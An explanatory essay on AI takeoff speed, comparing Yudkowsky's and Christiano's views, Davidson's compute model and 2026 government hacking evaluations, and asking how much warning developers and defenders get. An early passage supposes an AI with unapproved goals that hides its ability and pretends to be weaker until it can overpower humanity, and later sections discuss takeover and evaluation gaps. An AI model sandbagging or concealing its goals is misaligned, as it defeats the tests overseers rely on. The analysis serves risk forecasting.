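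AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a better example. According to Yudkowsky, AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's structure, and the first version wasn't. Christiano said he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed that its value was pretty small. Two of its developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Christiano's guess looks too low, though a prize doesn't measure economic value.

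Thresholds also arise from the AI's incentives. If an AI has goals its operators would not approve of and can conceal only 95% of what it is doing, they will catch it, so its best strategy is to behave. If it can conceal everything, its best strategy may be to act. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could defeat humanity. It should lie low for a year and pretend to be less capable than it is. Its ability would rise smoothly throughout, but people would see a slowdown and then a catastrophe. Christiano's step therefore requires accurate measurements as well as smooth progress.

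Regulation also delays the effects of AI capabilities. Yudkowsky points out that it makes little difference whether an AI designs a vaccine in an hour or a day if companies then wait a long time for permission to sell it. He thinks AI could remain a minor part of the economy until it is powerful enough to bypass governments.

Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment leave plenty of room for growth, and that it is unlikely every country would refuse to build them. This seems right for the world as a whole, and rules matter even less inside an AI company that uses its own systems for research. But he conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. Smooth progress in capabilities would not prevent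 that.

Chimpanzees and humans are another case of similar machinery with very different effects. Christiano answers that AI companies optimise for usefulness and evolution didn't, but one of Yudkowsky's points still holds. A fairly small number of genetic changes opened up many new skills at once, so there must be designs in which a small change has very broad effects.

Companies may still find useful things in between before they find such a design. AI Impacts argues that if someone had selected for human-like success, they could probably have made creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat worse. It also doubts that human success comes mainly from individual intelligence, since language lets people pass on what they learn.

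Astral Codex Ten worked out what the analogy implies if taken literally. About seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. The newsletter calls this comparison forced and concludes that the chimpanzee case deserves little weight. That seems right, because we can't infer how companies will develop software from one uncontrolled example in biology.

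### Mediocre self-improvement before great self-improvement

Yudkowsky expects a sudden takeoff mainly because he thinks AI systems will eventually improve themselves. Christiano applies the same argument as before, that an AI mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it.

Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation. A pile with k = 0.999 differs very little from one with k = 1.001. But if each starts with a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations the first has about 45 left and the second has about 22 billion.

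This shows how a smooth change in input can have an abrupt effect. However, the reaction in the second pile grows by only 0.1% per generation, and it grows quickly because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If a generation of AI takes months to train, an AI that passes the equivalent threshold will start to grow without limit, but not overnight.

Christiano's other argument concerns the point when AI takes over from human researchers. He expects this to happen when AI is about as fast as they are, since a faster AI would have overtaken them earlier. If human researchers need about a year to make AI twice as useful, the next doubling at the crossover should also take around a year, not ten seconds. Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could measure the speed of AI research this way, and asked what would be on the vertical axis.

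Even if Christiano is right about the crossover, progress after it could be very fast. During the exchange he mentioned doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months as an example of continuous acceleration. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings fit into 24 months without a jump at any point. After five of them, when AI is 32 times as good as at the start, only about three weeks of the 24 months remain.

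### Smooth and still fast

Continuous progress can still be fast. In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a model of how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. His central estimate was about three years, with AI far beyond human ability less than a year later. In its account of the model, Astral Codex Ten compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still steep.

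Davidson measures progress in effective computation, meaning the computation used to train an AI, adjusted for better algorithms. The length of takeoff then depends on how much more of it the later AI needs, and how quickly the supply grows:

| Davidson's estimate | Extra effective computation needed | Growth per year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 times | 100 times | half a year |
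| Median | about 3,000 times | about 20 times | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 100 million times | about 3 times | 16 years |

The growth is so fast partly because training an AI takes far more computation than running it. In one of Davidson's examples, a company trains a human-level AI over four months, then uses a tenth of the same computers to run 100 million copies of it. He assumes that doubling the quality of AI software would by then take four million years of researchers' work. Divided among 100 million copies, that work would take about two weeks, though Davidson says about a month.

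Researchers also need experiments, training runs and new chips, which copies of an AI can't simply think into existence. Davidson represents this with a standard economic formula. In a simplified version, the speed of research is:

speed = (s × A^ρ + (1 − s))^(1/ρ)

Here s is the share of research tasks that AI does, A is how many times more work it puts into them than people did, and ρ measures how badly the remaining tasks hold everything up. Davidson uses ρ = −0.5. With A = 10,000, the formula gives:

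| Share of tasks done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 20% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 3.9 |
| 90% | 84 |
| 99% | about 2,500 |
| 100% | 10,000 |

The simplified version illustrates why a smooth rise in what AI can do may have abrupt effects, though it ignores the extra effort people could put into the remaining tasks and the difficulty of dividing research among millions of workers. Going from no automation to half makes research about four times as fast, while going from 90% to 100% makes it more than 100 times as fast. Christiano expected that by the time people dropped out of research, they would be adding a little to its output rather than holding it back. But with these numbers, people doing the last 1% of tasks hold research back by a factor of four.

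Davidson estimated a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and a 50% chance that it would last less than three years, if AGI arrives this century. He gave only about a 6% chance to a jump equal to more than ten years of progress around human level. So nearly all of the speed in his forecast comes from steep but continuous progress.

Davidson's model mostly assumes continuous progress, so we can't use it to find out whether progress will be continuous. If somebody invents a kind of AI that works much better than today's, as researchers at MIRI think possible, estimates based on computation will be irrelevant. The model's dates have also held up poorly. Davidson guessed that investors would start taking AI seriously around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten already considered far too late in 2023.

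Davidson's work is another reason to stop using the word "slow" for a continuous takeoff. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complains that people hear it as a claim about calendar time. A smooth takeoff may well finish earlier than a sharp one, because AI starts helping with AI research sooner. In Davidson's model, shortening takeoff by two years while holding the difficulty of AGI fixed delays AGI by three years.

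Yudkowsky thinks this framing is also misleading. People who expect a smooth takeoff usually also expect powerful AI to be harder to build, so on their view its large effects are further in the future.

"Continuous" isn't ideal either. An S-shaped curve is continuous, but it is hard to tell where it will level off before it bends, whereas a staircase is discontinuous but easy to predict after a few regular steps. People who ask whether AI progress will be continuous often want to know whether it will resemble past progress, but a curve without jumps can still depart from its earlier trend.

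### Which property matters for what

Four properties of a takeoff are worth distinguishing: whether it contains a jump, how steeply capabilities rise, how much calendar time it takes, and how much of it people could foresee.

| Question | Property that matters most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Are tests on today's system a good guide to the next one? | Size of the jumps | After a large jump, the new system may behave unlike anything its developers have tested |
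| Can people correct mistakes along the way? | Calendar time | People need weeks or months to find and fix a problem, however smooth the curve |
| Can people prepare for a particular danger? | Foreseeability | They have to know what to prepare for |
| Can one party get out of everybody else's reach? | Jumps, or steepness combined with an existing lead | Either can turn a few months' head start into a large gap in ability |

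These properties also affect each other. If progress is smooth, developers will have nearly human-level AI before human-level AI, and could use it to do years of safety research in a few months. A jump might also alert people who had become used to steady improvement, though perhaps too late to help. Google DeepMind's approximate continuity assumption mainly helps with the first question in the table.

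### Who gets ahead

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that whoever has it could take control of the world. AI Impacts says getting one "arguably" requires a large discontinuity. If every system is only slightly better than the last, rivals a few months behind will have systems nearly as good. Christiano adds that somebody could have built a weaker system earlier, gained a smaller military advantage, and used it to stop the leader.

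But how far behind the rivals are depends on the slope. If ability doubles every D months, a lead of L months is worth a factor of 2^(L/D). For a six-month lead:

- If ability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable.
- If it doubles every three months, the leader is 4 times as capable.
- If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

If the leader keeps its best system secret for a few months during a steep takeoff, it could get very far ahead with no break in the trend. But rivals can narrow the gap by copying or stealing the leader's work, and nobody knows which factor would be decisive.

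Yudkowsky also objects that, in Christiano's scenario, the leader's weaker competitors would need to be able to control the most powerful AI they could build. If they can't use their systems safely, those systems won't protect them. He also notes that large leads exist in industries where everyone knows the way forward, such as chip manufacturing. Christiano expected competitors to erode Nvidia's lead in AI chips, but five years later Nvidia still dominates that market.

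Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the researchers behind *AI 2027*, argues that a takeover may not need a huge initial advantage, because a small one can grow. Hernán Cortés landed with a few hundred soldiers and conquered the Aztec Empire in about two years. Kokotajlo also points out that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, while world output still grew at about its old rate. Something similar could happen with AI if governments kept the best systems for themselves, or if an AI gained political influence before it had much effect on the economy.

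His examples are better evidence that output is a poor alarm than that one party would win. Cortés depended on local allies and was helped by smallpox, and the Europeans took two centuries and spent much of that time fighting one another. Still, the examples are a serious problem for Christiano's test, because control of the world could change hands before either doubling even if AI improved smoothly.

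One party can still benefit from a jump that others foresaw. Germany, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union all started work on an atomic bomb during the Second World War, but the United States built one first because it could spend far more on the project. The jump was worth thousands of years of progress, yet the United States was the only country with the bomb for just four years. It did not take over the world in that time, partly because it had few bombs at first and little wish to start another war.

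Foresight helps rivals most when they can act on it cheaply. A company that expected reasoning models could start its own reinforcement learning on the computers it already had. Knowing that the next advance will come from an enormous data centre is much less useful to a company that can't afford one.

The makers of an advance can also foresee it when others can't. They can buy chips, sign contracts and talk to governments before their rivals know there is anything to copy. They would have this advantage even if the new system were exactly on trend.

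## Warning time

A company that knows what its next system will be able to do can start preparing before anybody else. It will finish in time only if its warning time is at least as long as its response time. Warning time runs from the moment an actor has enough reason to act until the capability arrives. Response time is how long that actor needs to put an adequate safeguard in place.

Some actors can take much longer than others to respond to the same capability. A software company might fix a flaw in a day, while a hospital might take a year to replace the equipment that contains it.

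### Four cases with the same safeguard

Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build. The actor tests the best AI systems regularly and starts work when one of them reaches an eighth of the dangerous level, which leaves three doublings to go. The warning time then depends on how capability grows and on what the actor foresaw:

| Case | What happens | Warning time | Compared with nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
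| Steady growth | Capability doubles every four months | 12 months | 3 months to spare |
| Unforeseen jump | Capability doubles every four months up to a quarter of the dangerous level, then gains the last two doublings at once | 4 months | 5 months short |
| Fast steady growth | Capability doubles every six weeks, or month and a half | 4.5 months | 4.5 months short |
| Foreseen jump | The same jump happens, but 18 months ahead the actor gives it a 30% probability, and the actor prepares for anything above 25% | 18 months | 9 months to spare |

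Neither case of steady growth has a discontinuity, but the safeguard is ready in one and late in the other. In the two cases with a jump, the jumps are the same size, but only the actor who saw the jump coming is ready.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that if AI capability grows steadily but faster than people's ability to control it, the gap between them widens without any jump. It adds that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate, since that depends on how large the gap was to begin with and how long it has been growing.

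The 25% threshold comes from comparing the cost of preparing with the harm that preparation would prevent, as with the drawbridge in Duluth. Preparing makes sense once the probability of the danger exceeds the cost divided by the harm, so an actor with a 25% threshold thinks that preparing costs a quarter as much as the harm. With a 50% threshold, the same actor would have waited for the test results and had four months to prepare. Acting on the forecast takes some courage, because 18 months before the jump, the best system is at about a ninetieth of the dangerous level and the tests show nothing alarming. In 1940, the physicists who expected an atomic bomb were in a similar position.

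Without a forecast, an actor can still gain time by setting the alarm lower. If capability doubles every D months, the response takes R months, and the actor wants to allow for a jump of J doublings, the right place for the alarm is:

alarm level = dangerous level × 2^−(R/D + J)

If a response takes nine months and capability doubles every four months, the alarm can be set at about a fifth of the dangerous level, assuming no jumps. To allow for a jump of two doublings, it has to be set at about a nineteenth. If capability doubles every six weeks, it has to be set at one sixty-fourth even without a jump. The lower the alarm is set, the more often people will build expensive safeguards against systems that couldn't have done much harm.

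Infrequent testing also reduces warning time. If the actor tests every three months, it may notice the alarm up to three months late, which is the whole margin in the case of steady growth.

### Precursors and safety buffers

AI developers use a version of this model. Several have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the company promises to have particular safeguards in place. Because safeguards take time to build, the company also tests for precursors. For example, the ability to attack a known flaw when someone points it out might be a precursor to finding unknown flaws unaided. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is the safety buffer. As long as the company finds no precursor in its tests, it assumes it can safely train a somewhat stronger model.

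Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, find this idea stated in the early frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and implied in OpenAI's. They work at MIRI and think that the frameworks rely on it too heavily. The method assumes that every dangerous ability has a measurable precursor, and that testers will find the precursor first. They describe two ways in which it can fail:

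- The buffer is smaller than the company thought, so the dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled test.
- The precursor and the dangerous ability arrive together, perhaps because one improvement produced both, so there is no warning at all.

More frequent tests help with the small buffer, but they do nothing when the precursor and the danger arrive together.

A low test score can also understate what the current model can do. On one test of whether models could exploit a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5% of the time. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools, and it succeeded 71% of the time on the first try and every time when allowed several tries. A company with a warning threshold of 30% would have had no warning from the first test, although the model could already score well above that with better tools.

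The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that a conceptual breakthrough may not improve capabilities immediately, because developers have to adapt a new algorithm to their hardware and existing software. That delay would give people some warning. But the report also says that some innovations have much stronger effects in large training runs than in small ones. The small experiments where researchers would look for early signs may then show little of what the full-sized model will be able to do.

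Barnett and Thiergart treat misuse by people as the easier problem. A developer can test a finished model thoroughly before deciding whether to release it, and withholding it can prevent misuse as long as nobody steals it. A model with harmful goals of its own may become dangerous during training or when the company starts using it internally, so a test on the finished model may come too late.

Their argument shows that tests for precursors can't guarantee a warning. Whether the tests usually provide one is an empirical question, and the best public evidence on it is about hacking.

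### Hacking in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can break into computer systems. One of its measures is an 80% time horizon, like METR's, for hacking tasks. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gave AISI's estimate that the length of some hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute had revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends.

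Even before the new models arrived, the better estimate of the doubling time had shortened the expected warning. An alarm set at an eighth of some dangerous level gives 24 months of warning with a doubling every eight months, but about 14 with a doubling every 4.7 months.

AISI can't say how far above the trend the new models are. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Each doubling above the trend would mean a model arrived 4.7 months early, but nobody can count the doublings when a model solves even the longest tasks every time. In May, AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

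There was an earlier warning sign, but it came late. AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed 16 steps on average. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Someone who treated a half-finished attack as the warning would have had about two months' notice. A later version of Mythos Preview then finished in six of ten attempts and also solved a second range that no model had solved before, so the tests had to measure improvements within a single model as well as between models.

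People disagree about whether Mythos was off-trend. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which includes some private benchmarks. Anthropic's models followed a clear line on this version until Mythos scored above it. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted the scores to Epoch AI's public scale and argued that Mythos broke the trend only for Anthropic's models, which had been well behind OpenAI's and were now slightly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this comparison meant much.

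The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who describes the dispute in *Claude Mythos #3*, takes a position between them. He thinks Mythos should be compared with Anthropic's earlier models, because it probably shares their weaknesses on this index and so should have kept underperforming. But Mythos is larger than those models, and he does not consider it a trend break after allowing for its size and the time that had passed. He adds that being able to train such a large model usefully was "effectively a trend break".

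Which comparison to use depends on who needs the warning. Anthropic's safeguards have to keep up with Anthropic's models, so the company should use its own trend line. A bank must defend against the best model anyone can use, so it should use the trend line for all companies. Naam's argument works for the bank when it comes to general ability, but it doesn't explain the hacking results, because AISI's trend already covered the best models of several companies, and GPT-5.5 exceeded it too. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a separate test by the security firm XBOW, in which Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. That is a big improvement, though less dramatic than the break in AISI's chart.

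On 5 February 2026, OpenAI began, as a precaution, to treat its model GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached the "High" threshold for hacking ability. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was "Critical", the highest level, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra was. OpenAI says that a model at that level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

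The "High" label gave almost seven months' warning before the "Critical" one, while the announcement in August gave 25 days. Astra was close to trend on Epoch AI's general index but was a larger step in hacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares it with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult, "elite" challenges.

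Unlike a hospital, a developer whose safeguards are late can keep its model to itself until they are ready. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, monitored all of its work inside the company and trained it to resist people who try to trick it into helping with attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of such tricks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still complied with about one request in twelve. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, somebody who made twelve would have about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also watches for risky accounts, which should make repeated attempts harder.

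### Time for everyone else

One company's safeguards only postpone the problem for businesses and governments. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, so anybody can run it and remove its safeguards. AISI finds that a leading open-weight model trails the best models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Barry makes a similar estimate for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model would match Astra between January and April 2027. A business that needs nine months to prepare and started when OpenAI announced Astra's rating in September 2026 would be two to five months late. AISI expects that open-weight models may reach comparable ability in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's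 toughest cyber test*.

Defenders did use some of the time. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to search for flaws before it was widely available. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. By October, two pilot projects in the British government had found and fixed over a thousand potential weaknesses in its systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

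After a flaw is found, the response time includes the time it takes to get a correction onto everybody's computer. Until then, the correction can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used corrections to the code that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days.

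AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a research company's well-defended network and has no planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

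AISI made a dated, specific forecast with better access to the models than almost anyone outside the companies, and it was wrong. OpenAI's September statement about Critical models gave readers some reason to doubt the forecast, though AISI may have made it before that statement.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several weaknesses in the result as evidence about real attacks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and one of Windows' standard password protections was off. A mistake in setting up the network also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI considers the result a minimum, because bigger budgets, better tools or human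 guidance could help a model do better.

### Sudden gains that developers can tolerate

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues argue that developers don't need perfect predictions, because sudden gains are acceptable if they are "not too large", "not too frequent" and "not too general". This offers an answer to critics like Barnett and Thiergart. Frequency matters because companies could not sustain an emergency effort after every surprise. The less predictable the gains, the wider the safety margins have to be, and if gains were completely unpredictable, no practical margin would be wide enough.

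Shah and colleagues had good evidence for the condition on size in 2025. On most tasks with reported emergent abilities, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. They found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to scoring above 90%, and in those they examined, the model used about ten times as much training computation as the previous one.

In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did, which looks like a jump of the size the condition rules out. But a nearly successful attack earns no credit on a range, which makes jumps look bigger, and the mistake in the network made this range easier. On Irregular's tests, which have many separate challenges, the biggest rise was 49 points. So the underlying skill probably didn't go from nothing to reliable in one step. For someone defending a network, however, completed attacks are what matter, and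 by that measure the condition failed.

The condition on frequency also looks doubtful. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 broke AISI's trend in the spring, and Astra made another large step by September. In December, AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. A large developer may still be able to manage two surprises in about five months, but they are hard to describe as rare.

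The evidence supports the generality condition best, at least until the autumn. Astra was near trend on the general index while its hacking improved sharply. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 weakens the case somewhat, because Bogaart and colleagues report that its November score on the same index was above the pre-Astra trend.

The condition also relies on a model's weaker skills to limit an unexpectedly strong one, which may not work for hacking. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools. A network attack already requires most of the planning skills that were supposed to be the bottleneck, so a jump in hacking ability can be narrow on a general index and still remove that protection.

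Approximate continuity concerns progress relative to computation and research effort, so these results don't refute it. The leading companies don't publish enough about those inputs for outsiders to check whether it holds. If Mythos was above trend because it was larger, as Mowshowitz thinks, it could fit the assumption well, but that wouldn't have given a bank any more time to prepare for it.

Shah and colleagues also expect AI to do much of the work of responding. If AI systems speed up safety research as much as they speed up AI research, a response that takes nine months today might take one month. The disclosures in June suggest this could work for tasks like finding flaws. AI will help much less when people have to test a repair on a hospital's equipment, replace an old machine or pass a law.

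### Why people may not act on a warning

Warning time starts when an actor has enough reason to act, but the actor may still do nothing. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains this with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students answered a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two people who had been told to ignore it, only 10% reported it.

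According to Yudkowsky, people look to others to find out whether an event is an emergency, while trying to look calm themselves. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, but everyone hears it and knows that the others do too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He argued that AGI would have no such alarm, and that most experts would keep calling it distant until very shortly before it arrived, because they judge its difficulty by how hard it would be with their current tools. If he is right, a forecaster who gives a jump a 30% chance 18 months ahead may persuade nobody to prepare for it.

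The events of 2026 are some evidence against a strong version of this. Within weeks of the first tests of Mythos, British ministers wrote to warn businesses and told company boards to take direct responsibility for security, as Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* reports. Software makers fixed flaws at a record rate. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that hacking is a familiar danger with familiar remedies, which people can adopt without believing in AGI.

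Capability thresholds are an attempt to supply the alarm that Yudkowsky says is missing. If a company announces in advance what it will do when a model becomes "Critical", its staff don't have to wait for others to look worried before they act. This is probably the best answer to his argument, although the company still runs most of the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the rules.

A jump may warn people better than steady progress does. The British government announced the eight-month doubling time in December 2025 without making any recommendations, and ministers wrote to businesses only after Mythos. People get used to steady progress, even when it is fast, but a model that suddenly does something new makes the news. This is only one example, and Mythos was also more dangerous than earlier models, so the jump may not have caused the reaction.

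Whether such an alarm comes in time depends on how close the system already is to the dangerous level when the jump happens. Suppose again that capability doubles every four months and a jump of two doublings occurs. If the jump starts at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level, it takes the system to one sixteenth, and people who take notice have 16 months left. If it starts at a quarter of the dangerous level, it takes the system all the way there, and they have no time left.

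Even a clear warning that everyone has heard may not be enough. In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins use the term "predictable surprise" for an event that catches an organisation off guard although its leaders had all the information they needed to foresee it. One of their main examples is the attacks of 11 September 2001. American government auditors had reported for years that airport security was weak, and airlines had resisted the cost of improving it.

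Bazerman and Watkins trace these failures to ordinary incentives as well as errors of judgment. Prevention costs money now, but its benefits are uncertain and come later. If it works, nothing happens and nobody gets credit. Often a small group that would have to pay for prevention lobbies against it. In AI forecasting terms, a predictable surprise is foreseeable, and someone has usually foreseen it, but the organisation acts as if nobody could have.

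Ordinary computer security has most of these features. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's Peter Haigh advised organisations to take old systems offline, protect administrators' accounts and keep tested backups. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he acknowledged that none of this was new and only the urgency had changed. Organisations that haven't done these things have lacked money or motivation more than warning.

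Hindsight bias can make a surprise look more predictable than it was, because investigators rarely count the warnings that came to nothing. Someone who prepares for every danger with a 30% probability will prepare for something that doesn't happen about seven times out of ten. That is the right policy if the harm is large enough, but a manager who has paid for several safeguards that weren't needed may struggle to get money for the next one. Still, past forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low, so false alarms seem a smaller risk here than late warnings.

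Actors can reduce the cost of false alarms by choosing safeguards that are useful anyway, such as backups and well-protected accounts, which also protect against human criminals. If these everyday benefits cover half the cost of a safeguard, only the other half depends on the forecast being right, and a 25% threshold for acting falls to 12.5%. The actor can then start earlier and on weaker evidence, without knowing exactly which model will arrive or when. A good forecast is worth much more for safeguards with no everyday use, such as ways to check whether an AI is hiding its goals from its developers.
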